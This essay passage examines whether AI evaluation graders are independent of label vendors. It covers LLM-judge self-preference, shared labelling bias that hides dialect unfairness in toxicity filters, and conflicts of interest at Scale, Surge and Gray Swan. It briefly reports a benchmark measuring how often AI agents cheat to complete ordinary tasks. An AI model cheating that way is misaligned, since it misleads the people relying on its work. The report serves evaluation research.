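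Style also helps explain why obvious remedies fail. To compare remedies, Li and colleagues collected human verdicts on pairs of answers in which one came from a student of GPT-4. They defined error bias as how often the judge chose the student when people had preferred the other model, minus the rate of the opposite mistake, so an even-handed judge would score zero. The bias started at 17.8. It was 18.3 with an instruction to be impartial, 18.7 with paraphrasing, and 20.7 with a single correction applied to every verdict. Making the judge reason step by step lowered it to 15.6.

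Only contextual calibration made a large difference, cutting the bias to 7.3, about two fifths of its original size. It estimates the judge's bias from a separate set of similar comparisons and corrects each new verdict for it. To use it, a developer has to suspect a relationship between the judge and the model and have suitable comparisons available. It's odd that paraphrasing failed, given the result of the rewriting experiment, but the two tests used different judges and data, so it's unclear how much a developer can rely on rewriting.

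### Judges that favour their own answers and relatives

A judge can also favor a model it never trained, so a developer who replaces a vendor's raters with an LLM judge may introduce a new link between the grader and the model being graded. Part of the apparent leakage in the results could also be a judge's preference for text that resembles its own.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, ran a fully crossed test with four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Each family's judge compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in total. The answers from a judge's own family came from a different model than the judge itself. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points relative to the other three judges' verdicts on the same answers.

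A single judge's record can be misleading. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, which looks neutral, but the other judges gave them only 42.1%, a difference of 7.6 points. Qwen's judge also favoured its own family by 7.6 points, but its record looked far more biased because all the judges tended to favour Qwen's answers. A common measure of favouritism compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. Here it would have rated Qwen's judge as biased and Yi's as unbiased, because it mostly measured how good the answers were.

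Controlling for human annotators' verdicts didn't reduce the effect. But swapping the order of two answers changed the judge's choice of winner in 55.4% of cases. Awuni and colleagues counted those cases as ties, which removes the preference for a position but also hides any family preference in them. Answers from a judge's own family were also more predictable to it, word by word, and controlling for this reduced the statistical association between family and preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because more predictable text may also be better.

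Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found a similar pattern when 12 models captioned images and graded one another's captions. Every model favoured its own captions after adjustment for caption quality and judge severity. Some related models also favoured each other, and the researchers suspect this is because of overlapping training data and reused components. That would be close to two models sharing a label vendor, though they didn't test the effects of data and components separately. Combining several judges' scores reduced the bias.

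A judge may appear to prefer its own answers partly because it can't tell good answers from bad on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model of equal ability. Studies that skip this comparison can count ordinary judging errors as self-preference.

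Hiding the author's name is an easy safeguard, but the evidence conflicts on whether it reduces self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. Revealing the names changed the effect by only about 8%, and if anything reduced it. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Self-preference vanished when their judges didn't know the author, while a "self" or "other" label pushed scores up or down whether or not it was true.

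The tasks may account for the difference. Chae and colleagues' judges scored selections, which carry little style, while the medical judges read written answers, which carry more. If judges prefer their own outputs mainly because of style, a name would add little to a text already in the judge's style, but it would be the only cue in a text without one. This guess fits both results and the rewriting experiment, but no study has tested it. Predictability alone also doesn't seem to fully explain the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were about equally predictable to a judge, and on programming tasks the judges still favoured their own.

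### Real vendors, but only one set of graders

*Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a test with real vendors. The researchers hired two commercial labelling firms through an Amazon marketplace to list what the customer had used the product for in each of 2,000 reviews. They also labelled the same reviews themselves, had GPT-4 label them, and trained identical small models on each set of labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on GPT-4's labels scored 0.618, the one trained on the researchers' labels scored 0.598, and the two trained on the vendors' labels scored 0.296 and 0.179.

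The vendors' labels may well have been poor, as Kohlenberg and colleagues conclude, but the researchers also labelled the test reviews, which gave an advantage to the model trained on their own labels. GPT-4's labels had a smaller advantage of the same kind, because the researchers had chosen its instructions by checking the results against their own labels. The vendors also seem to have had a narrower idea of what counts as a use. They found one in 24% and 18% of the reviews, against about 30% for the researchers, so their models learned to predict fewer uses. If each vendor had labelled the test reviews too, the scores could have shown how much of the gap came from careless work and how much from a different standard.

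## Can a shared vendor hide bias against a group?

Fairness audits are more vulnerable to shared errors than ordinary accuracy tests. A fairness audit usually compares error rates between groups, such as how often a filter removes harmless posts by speakers of two dialects. But the auditor counts an error only where the filter disagrees with the graders' labels. If the filter learns a prejudice from its training labels and the graders share that prejudice, the auditor won't count the errors that make up the bias.

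### How a fourfold gap becomes zero

Suppose Tern's developer also runs a forum for tenants and trains a filter to remove toxic posts, using labels from Alder. Alder's labellers wrongly mark as toxic 20% of harmless posts in a minority dialect and 5% of harmless posts in the standard language. The filter copies these errors exactly, so out of 1,000 harmless posts of each kind, it removes 200 dialect posts and 50 standard ones.

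The false-positive rate is the number of harmless posts the filter removes divided by the total number of harmless posts. Both counts depend on who decides which posts are harmless.

| | Dialect | Standard language |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the filter removes | 200 | 50 |
| Posts that graders with Alder's habits call harmless | 800 | 950 |
| False-positive rate they find | 0 / 800 = 0% | 0 / 950 = 0% |
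| Posts that accurate independent graders call harmless | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False-positive rate they find | 200 / 1,000 = 20% | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |

The accurate graders find that the filter removes harmless posts by dialect speakers four times as often as harmless posts by others. Graders that share Alder's labeling habits find no errors. An auditor could notice without any labels that the filter removes far more dialect posts, but Alder's labels would make the difference look justified, because they imply that dialect speakers wrote more toxic posts.

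### Dialect and toxicity labels

The labelling error in this example has a well-known precedent. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. Crowd workers from the same vendor, Figure Eight, had labelled both. The more a tweet's wording suggested African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (correlation 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

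A correlation can't show whether the workers or the tweets were responsible, so Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 of the tweets and told some workers the tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. The workers rated whether a tweet could offend anyone on a scale from 0 to 1, and tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 without this information and 0.44 with it. So part of the apparent offensiveness came from how people read the tweets, although some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

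Sap and colleagues also trained a classifier on each collection and scored it against that collection's own labels. The same vendor therefore supplied the labels for both training and scoring, yet a large bias was still visible. In the smaller collection, the classifier marked as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that workers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in English typical of white users. In the larger collection, the corresponding rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

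The likely reason is that the classifiers added mistakes of their own, since they seem to have treated dialect words as a sign of offence even in tweets that the workers had marked as harmless. A shared reference standard still exposes mistakes that the model adds, and hides only those it copies. The true gap was probably wider, because the workers had probably marked some harmless tweets as offensive too. The classifiers were also small by current standards. In image recognition, larger networks copied wrong labels more closely than smaller ones, so a more capable filter might show a smaller gap against the same labels without being any fairer.

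### How few wrong labels it takes

An auditor who distrusts the labels can ask how wrong they would have to be to change the audit's conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for scores that predict whether an offender will reoffend. Developers train and test such scores on arrests, because nobody observes all offences. If police are more likely to arrest black offenders than white ones for the same offence, the training labels and the test labels contain the same bias.

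COMPAS, a commercial score for US defendants, passed a calibration test because black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues then supposed that some white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, while the records for black defendants were complete. If these hidden reoffenders made up 7% of white defendants, COMPAS might fail the test however their scores were distributed. At 4%, it might fail for some distributions. COMPAS would fail a different test, which compares the groups at each score level, with only 20 hidden reoffenders if all of them had a score of 8, or with 30 if no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any level had escaped arrest.

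Hidden cases can also explain why a score looks biased when it isn't. A score that Fogliato and colleagues built appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders in Pennsylvania sentencing records. Hidden reoffenders amounting to 3% of white offenders could account for that. In the level-by-level test, accounting for it took 1,001 hidden reoffenders, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders, counting the hidden ones. These calculations place the hidden cases where they have the most effect, so they show only what the data can't rule out.

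The same calculation applies to the forum. Alder's graders found that the filter had removed none of 800 harmless dialect posts. If 43 of the 200 posts they called toxic were actually harmless, the filter's removal rate for harmless dialect posts would be 43 / 843, or 5.1%. Mistakes in 4.3% of the dialect labels would therefore be enough to hide a five-point gap.

### One model, two sets of labels

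The closest experiment on a shared label source comes from medical imaging. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) audited a model that outlines bones and discs in neck scans. It scored the model's outlines of 76 scans twice, once against experts' outlines and once against those of a second model trained on some of the same expert labels. On a scale where 100 means perfect overlap, the audited model scored 89.7 against the experts and 97.3 against the second model. The gap between its best and worst age groups was 2.7 points when scored against the experts, but only 0.6 against the second model.

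The related reference hid most of the gap but made the tiny remaining difference easier to detect statistically, because scores within each age group varied only about a quarter as much. Eleven of 63 tests were significant, all for age, compared with none against the expert labels. An auditor who looked only at significance would have concluded there was a bias against older patients. Juni and colleagues consider the difference clinically negligible and attribute it to wear in the ageing spine.

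A biased reference that was not used in training can instead exaggerate a gap between groups. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) tested a model that outlines breast tumours. The gap between younger and older patients was 4.0 points when the model was scored against experts' outlines, and 5.6 points when it was scored against outlines from an automatic tool that did worse on younger patients. A model trained on the tool's outlines had a larger gap of 6.6 points when scored against the experts' outlines.

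Labels can also get worse while audit results appear to improve. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trimmed the outlines of women's faces in a collection of photographs and trained models on the result.

| Share of women's outlines trimmed | Gap between men and women, trimmed labels | Gap between men and women, original labels |
|---|---|---|
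| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

With only the trimmed labels, an auditor would have seen slight progress while the true gap tripled.

*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) flipped some toxicity labels on comments about Black people, trained a classifier on the result, and tested it on about 50,000 comments with unflipped labels. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, was about 0.14 lower for comments about Black people than for comments about white people. Biased labels alone can therefore create a disparity that separate labels reveal. The study was about auditing with fewer queries, and it does not show how much of the gap would have been hidden if the test labels had been flipped too.

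In a chat assistant like Tern, the prejudice can also enter through the reward model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American English than on texts in mainstream English, and often scored the dialect texts lower.

### When the second vendor shares the prejudice

Suppose the developer now hires Birch, an invented rival of Alder, to grade the filter. If Birch's raters mark the same 200 dialect posts and 50 standard posts as toxic, the audit result is again 0 / 800 and 0 / 950. That result is still false, even if Birch shares no staff, owners or guidelines with Alder.

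The overlap would rarely be complete. Suppose Birch's raters wrongly mark as many posts as Alder's did, but the filter removes only 70% of those posts. The raters would then find rates of 60 / 800, or 7.5%, and 15 / 950, or 1.6%, a gap of about six points instead of 15. If their mistakes were unrelated to the filter's, they would find 160 / 800 and about 48 / 950, which are the correct rates of 20% and 5%, even though they are as prejudiced as Alder's raters. The audit fails only to the extent that the mistakes fall on the same posts. Mistakes caused by prejudice often do, because raters react to the same words.

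There is good evidence that such prejudice extends beyond one labelling project. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets. The classifiers from all five datasets were more likely to call tweets in African American English abusive. The review also covers a 2022 study of annotators, in which those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

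Changing the LLM judge may not help either. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models from nine organisations the same texts in standard American English and African American English. Eighteen rated the African American English versions as more toxic, and all 19 rated them as less professional. The toxicity test used only 20 pairs of messages, with dialect features added from a list, so it is better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size.

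Different tools sometimes give different results. *Not Safe for All* (2026) compared safety filters for image generators. One blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 points more often than in standard American English, while another tended to miss toxic prompts in dialect.

An unrelated grader can also make a system look biased when it isn't. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, tested speech recognition from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on recordings of 112 students in India. For the reference text, they hired urban transcribers, who corrected rural students' grammar despite instructions not to. The software transcribed what the students had said, so it appeared to make more mistakes on rural speech. The gap disappeared once the researchers repaired the reference transcripts. Birch's raters therefore need to know the dialect as well as be separate from Alder's.

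### Tests that need no labels

Auditors can avoid relying on the reference standard by using paired prompts that differ only in the group named, like the questions sent to Tern under different names. Tern should treat both tenants alike, and auditors can check this without deciding what the right answer is.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models as hate-speech detectors on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95%, which would normally count as a pass. Yet changing the group changed the verdict in 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. Comparing the verdicts with the templates' labels showed that two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of them treated "I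 really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the sentence hate speech when it was about trans people.

Paired prompts miss mistakes that affect every group equally, and they can't test language that has no counterpart in another group. For example, some groups have reclaimed slurs that their members now use among themselves, and swapping the group's name doesn't produce an equivalent. One of Wang and Song's models wrongly flagged 13 harmless statements about Black people, eight of which contained reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that moderation by language models agreed with human judgement on such slurs about as often as chance, and frequently less. That finding depends on human labels, so the auditor still has to choose raters.

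The result also depends on how the prompt signals the group. In Törnberg's study, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3 percentage points on average. When the signal was dialect, all 19 rated the writer as less hireable, by about 30 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained against the name test because it is easy to run. A name-swap audit could then find no bias against Black applicants, or even a bias in their favour, while the model still rated them lower when the signal was dialect.

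GPT-4o shows a smaller difference of this kind in *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not* (2025). On questions about race and social class that the text didn't settle, the model recognised that the answer was unclear 92.9% of the time when the text stated people's identities, and 85.8% when it only hinted at them. Measured bias can also differ between hints at the same group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which both the size and the direction of the measured bias varied with the cue.

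Testing several cues, including dialect, reduces this problem, but someone has to confirm that two versions of a sentence mean the same thing. Free-text answers also need a grader. One common method uses a program to rate how positive both answers sound, but *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) warns that such programs may be biased themselves. Suppose two tenants ask Tern the same question under different names, and Tern tells one to send the landlord a firm letter and the other to apologise first. If Alder's raters find both replies suitable, the audit will report no bias.

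## Why would an organisation pay a second company to grade?

In the examples so far, Alder's raters graded honestly, but Tern's score was still too high. Alder also has a financial interest in that score. Suppose it earns $500,000 from supplying Tern's training labels and $20,000 from grading Tern. If Tern scores badly, the developer may conclude that the labels were poor and give the larger labelling contract to another vendor. A second company that sold no labels wouldn't face that risk.

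### The vendor's interest in its customers' scores

Bansal and Maini point out that a company selling both training data and evaluation has an incentive to design tests around its clients' strengths. It can do this even if it grades every answer correctly. Suppose Tern correctly answers 95% of questions about deposits, which Alder's labels covered well, and 70% of questions about eviction, which they barely covered. Tern would score 82.5% on a test split evenly between the two topics. If Alder devotes three quarters of the test to deposits, Tern scores nearly 89%.

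Scale AI has been in this position since May 2024, when it launched its SEAL rankings of language models while selling training data to some of the companies it ranked. OpenAI, a Scale customer, ranked first in three of the four initial categories and Anthropic in the fourth, according to SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024). Favouritism could explain that result, but so could an honest test, since OpenAI's models were among the strongest available. Bansal and Maini present no case of a SEAL ranking that favoured a customer, and their evidence of bias comes from the simulation with two language models. They disclose that Maini worked for DatologyAI, a company that curates training data.

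Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, which gave Scale a reason to favour its new part-owner. In spring 2026, however, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held all of the top five places that Scale Labs displayed from Showdown, Scale's newer ranking. This is evidence against crude favouritism, but it doesn't rule out a smaller boost for a weaker Meta model further down the list.

### Scale's safeguards

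Scale keeps the SEAL questions private so that developers can't train on them. But testing a commercial model sends the questions through the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. So by default, Scale ranks a developer's models only the first time it tests any of them on a given set of questions. It sometimes makes exceptions for major launches, and shows those models in grey with a warning. Graders have to pass interviews and complete tasks with known answers. Scale also announced plans for outside organisations to review its work.

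These rules make it harder for developers to learn the questions. But Scale knows the questions and also sells training data, and outsiders can't check how closely that data resembles the questions while both are secret.

For Showdown, which Scale launched in September 2025, contributors use various models for everyday tasks in a Scale app that occasionally asks them to choose between two answers. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) promises that Scale will not sell or share the last 60 days of these conversations, or any similar data from that period.

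The promise seems to stop covering a conversation after 60 days, so a developer could buy July's conversations and train a model on them for October's ranking. The developer wouldn't have October's questions, so the 60-day rule gives some protection against shared items, but much less against shared taste, because people who liked long answers with bullet points in July will probably still like them in October.

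The voters also come from Outlier, Scale's platform for contributors, and some of them may have produced training labels for a model they later compare. None of the safeguards Gu lists would prevent this. Contributors can skip the votes. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), they receive no pay for voting, only free access to models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month. That removes one reason to vote carelessly, but it doesn't change the preferences voters have already learned.

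A ranking can also be unfair when its operator isn't a label vendor. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that undisclosed private testing on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, benefited a handful of developers. A developer that tests many versions in private and publishes only the best gets an inflated score by luck alone. If luck moves each version's rating by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten equally good versions will score about 15 points too high on average. The paper's lead researchers work at Cohere, which develops models and so has an interest in how rankings treat smaller developers.

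### Selling the test and the training for it

A vendor that publishes a test may want models to do badly on it, at least at first. Low scores show developers a weakness, and the vendor can then sell them training data to fix it.

Surge AI, another label vendor, publishes benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and sells ready-made data and training services on the same website. Its *DAYJOB* (2026) gives AI agents 50 tax assignments containing 1,789 files. In one, a client who has moved out of her flat asks whether to sell it in October or January. Either date preserves a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but a good adviser would warn her that she could lose the tax break if the sale were delayed past the following August. Anthropic's Opus found that deadline in all five attempts and OpenAI's Astra in none. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best on the whole benchmark, passing 10.8% of the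 time.

That figure depends heavily on the pass mark, which requires an agent to meet at least 95% of an assignment's criteria. If an agent met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 39% of assignments with 20 criteria and 22% of those with 40. A strict pass mark is reasonable for tax work, where one omission can be expensive. It also promotes Surge's tax experts better than reporting that the agent met 90% of the criteria would.

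Mercor is in a similar position. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to the tasks that make up American jobs and estimates that 90% of working hours go on tasks with little or no coverage. The map includes Mercor's own APEX benchmarks, whose hidden questions Mercor can read. The map is useful to researchers, but it also shows where Mercor could sell new tests and data. Mercor warns that the map understates coverage because its list of benchmarks is incomplete.

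*AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, gives more examples. In it, Mercor describes a research agenda that runs from evaluation to data to further training, and estimates that leading developers have only 2% to 5% of the data they need. UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, publishes one benchmark of 3,213 expert cases and another of 106 tasks in business software. These examples don't show that the tests are unfair, since a company that employs tax lawyers or doctors is well placed to write both hard questions and good training examples.

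Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a November report on Chinese data firms, describes a cruder version of the business. A firm publishes a very hard benchmark and announces that nearly every leading model has failed it, except one partner's. When developers and their investors become anxious, the firm sells them a "sprint pack" of training data built from the same source as the test. Some of these tests are hard for bad reasons. Their questions are ambiguous, they join unrelated tasks into one very long one, or the program that checks the answers rejects unexpected but correct solutions.

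Huxiu relies largely on unnamed insiders and on a blog by Jinyan Su, a researcher who works on this stage of training. Su writes that a data firm wants models to score as low as possible on its benchmark, because otherwise nobody would buy its data. Huxiu also repeats several claims from 硅星人, so the two articles don't confirm each other on those points. The articles are reasonable evidence that people in the trade believe this happens, but not of how common it is. Organisations that don't sell data also make bad tests. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, and that 59.4% of 138 tasks checked had serious faults.

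Large buyers have started to test the data they pay for. They train a model with and without one vendor's data, compare the results, and permanently drop vendors whose data adds nothing. This works only if the vendor didn't also supply the test. If Tern's developer measured the benefit of Alder's data on Alder's own benchmark, a sprint pack would look valuable even if Tern had improved only on that benchmark. Paying someone else for the test questions would therefore help the developer even if it never published a score.

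### Results that outsiders will believe

Developers also pay outside graders because customers, regulators and the public discount what a company reports about itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It has therefore given deep access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and METR will publish its own conclusions. Anthropic says such evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

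AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks that organisations working inside a developer as evaluators have no other significant commercial business with that developer. However carefully Alder graded, it would fail this condition because of its contract for Tern's labels.

Companies can sell credibility because there is demand for trusted results. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results for 78 model releases. It keeps the test items private and has published an independence policy. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he calls the tests independent.

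Gray Swan does business with both companies. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of Gray Swan's platform. Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs the OpenAI Foundation committee that oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* lists services including private red-teaming, comparisons with competitors' models, and findings that a developer can cite when it releases a model. Gray Swan also offers a continuous stream of attack results for use in RLHF and other safety training, and sells safety training to developers who release their models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts). AI labs also help fund the prizes in its public red-teaming contests, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

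Two Gray Swan customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have the seven best results. Favouritism could explain this, but so could more ordinary causes. Both companies may work harder than their rivals to stop agents from cheating. Gray Swan's services may also make models safer, in which case its customers deserve their better scores. Meta is also a customer, and none of its models is among the seven.

Gray Swan's tests of resistance to attack could overstate a model's safety even if developers never see a private test item. Gray Swan draws attacks for these tests from its public contests, and it also sells developers access to contest results. A developer could train on those attacks and teach its model to resist the tricks that contestants favour. The model might then do better on Gray Swan's tests than against attackers who favour other tricks. A second company could check this by having people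 who had never entered the contests attack the same models.

### What the questions reveal to a rival

Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale, for $14.3 billion, showed how much developers worry about secrecy. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products to work on. The Star's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), a Reuters report, cites five sources who said Meta's competitors feared that working with Scale could expose their research priorities and plans. Google had planned to spend $200 million with Scale that year. heise online's *After Meta entry*, which also draws on Reuters, adds that Google was discussing the work with Scale's competitors and that Microsoft was considering similar plans.

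OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, initially said it would keep working with Scale (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*), but days later OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing Scale out. Scale had supplied only a small part of OpenAI's data, and OpenAI had begun to reduce the work before Meta's investment (Fortune, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). In all these reports, customers were concerned about secrecy, and nobody reported that they had lost faith in Scale's rankings.

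Scale's competitors described the episode in ways that favoured them. Bradley (2025), in *Meta, Scale, and the future of the AI data market*, wrote on Prolific's website that Prolific builds no models and has no conflicting incentives. Prolific may well not compete with its customers, but in the same article it offers them help with both training and evaluation, which is the conflict Bansal and Maini describe. Prolific's chief operating officer, Jemma White, told Asplund, in *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, that many customers had stepped back from Scale over independence and that some of the work had gone to Prolific. Prolific gains if buyers believe this, so the Reuters report is better evidence of what happened.

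Test questions can reveal as much as training data. If Tern's developer sends a grader 400 questions about commercial leases, the grader can guess what the next product will be. If a rival partly owns the grader, moving the work to another firm keeps that information from the rival. But it also shows the unreleased model to one more company that could leak it. 硅星人 reports that Mercor suffered a breach of four terabytes of data and that Meta suspended its work with the firm.

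### When a second company could make grading worse

Private tests are useful, and label vendors have the staff to write them. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) gives an example of why secrecy matters: GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones. The paper also reviews economic models in which secrecy discourages gaming, because developers who don't know how much each skill will count have a reason to work on all of them.

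Scale wrote a private set of mathematics problems, GSM1k, to match a popular public set. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* describes signs that some high-profile models had been fitted too closely to the public set. That result embarrassed companies that Scale might have wanted as customers, so a vendor's commercial interests don't always decide what it publishes.

A vendor also has a reputation to protect. If developers caught Alder rigging a test, it could lose its label contracts as well as its grading work. The reaction to Meta's investment suggests that buyers can act quickly once they see a conflict. But that investment was public, and a slight bias in a set of secret questions is hard to detect, so concern for its reputation restrains a vendor less when outsiders know little about the test.

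The most practical objection is that new graders may not know the product as well as Alder's workers do. Birch's raters might mark a correct answer about repainting as wrong because they know only the rule for short tenancies. The urban transcribers in India made a similar mistake when they "corrected" rural students' speech.

A second contract doesn't guarantee careful work, either. Huxiu traces one order for 100,000 questions and answers about law, medicine and programming. The buyer budgeted 50 yuan for each, but after several subcontractors took their share, the students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan. Buyers usually inspected only 3% to 5% of a delivery, so the contractors prepared the first 5% carefully and filled the rest with scripts. That order was for training data, but a grading company could subcontract the same way.

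For routine tests during development, Tern's developer may reasonably keep Alder's experienced raters and accept some bias, since it mainly wants to know whether this week's version is better than last week's. The bias matters more when the developer publishes a score or the housing office relies on one. White similarly says that developers use outside people alongside their internal raters, either for a second opinion or to reach groups missing from their own teams. She sells that service, but the arrangement makes sense on its merits.

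### Disclosure and internal walls

Bansal and Maini suggest two remedies for vendors that continue to do both jobs. One is a "Financial Incentive Statement", in which an evaluator declares its business relationships with the developers it grades. The other is to separate divisions whose interests conflict so that information doesn't pass between them, as regulations require of financial firms.

A useful statement would have to be specific. The housing office would learn very little from "The developer is a customer of Alder." It could judge the risk much better if Alder disclosed that it had earned $500,000 from Tern's labels, that 60 of its 90 graders had helped to write them, and that both teams had used the same guidelines. Disclosure would not change the score, so the housing office would still have to decide how much to discount it.

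In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluators because it requires them to disclose if a competitor owns them but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. He adds that the standard can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. A second company with no label contract could have the same incentive, so hiring one removes only part of the financial conflict.

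Truong and colleagues propose a different kind of openness, in which an evaluator would keep the questions and answers secret but publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. This would help with the slanted test of deposits and evictions if Alder also had to publish the share of questions on each topic. It wouldn't reveal whether the questions resembled the labels Alder had sold.

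An internal wall between the people who write test questions and the people who write training data could prevent that resemblance. A wall could also keep sales staff away from the grades. Scale's 60-day rule is a limited wall of this kind, since it restricts what Scale may sell and when. But a wall only stops people from passing things to each other, so it doesn't remove beliefs they already share. If Alder trained both teams on the same guidelines before separating them, both would already believe that a landlord may always charge for repainting.

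## What makes a grader independent?

A grader can be independent in one respect and not in another, as the example of an internal wall shows. Before trusting a score, a buyer can ask who owns the grader, who pays, who did the grading, which written guidelines they followed, which tools they used, and who controlled publication.

### Six parts that a buyer can check

Ownership is usually the easiest tie to find out about. The buyer needs to know whether the developer, a competitor or the label vendor owns part of the grading organisation, and whether any graders hold shares in the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that people recuse themselves if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in the company under evaluation.

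A grading fee that rises with Tern's score obviously compromises a grader's independence, but payment for other business with the developer can compromise it too. The same paper points to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars US financial auditors from providing certain other services to the companies they audit, and argues that organisations verifying AI shouldn't sell advice or remedies to the companies they evaluate. Training labels can be one of these remedies.

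The buyer can check for shared staff by comparing the list of graders with the list of labellers. Both lists should include trainers and supervisors, because someone who spent six weeks telling labellers to prefer cautious answers will probably give graders the same advice.

To check whether the guidelines are independent, the buyer can compare the labelling and grading documents. Graders will need some facts from the developer, such as which country's tenants Tern serves, but the rules for what counts as a good answer should come from another source, for instance tenancy lawyers working from the statute.

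For tools, the developer should name the exact model used as the LLM judge and every exact model that wrote or drafted training labels, because preference leakage was much stronger when the same model wrote the training answers and acted as judge than when the judge was only a related model.

Control over publication matters because a developer could pay five independent firms to grade Tern and publish only the best result. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, chooses its own methods and writes its own public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result for being unfavourable.

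Ownership and payment affect what a grader hopes to find. People, guidelines and tools affect what a grader believes is correct, so a grader that shares them with a vendor can also share the vendor's preferences and errors. Outsiders can rarely check all of these. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examined documented evaluation projects, judged independence from visible signs because the contracts were secret.

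### Five degrees of separation

A developer that wants more distance between labels and grades has roughly five options.

| Who grades | What this removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out raters at the same vendor | Habits of the individual labellers | The vendor's income from labels, its guidelines and its training | Very little |
| A walled-off team at the same vendor | Leaks of test questions, pressure from sales staff | The same owner and any beliefs the teams already share | Separate staff and managers |
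| A second vendor | The label contract's influence on the grades | Possibly the same freelancers, guidelines or LLM judge; hope of repeat business | Training new raters; showing the model to another firm |
| A non-profit evaluator | Owners who profit from the result | Dependence on donors and on the developer's permission | Few qualified staff |
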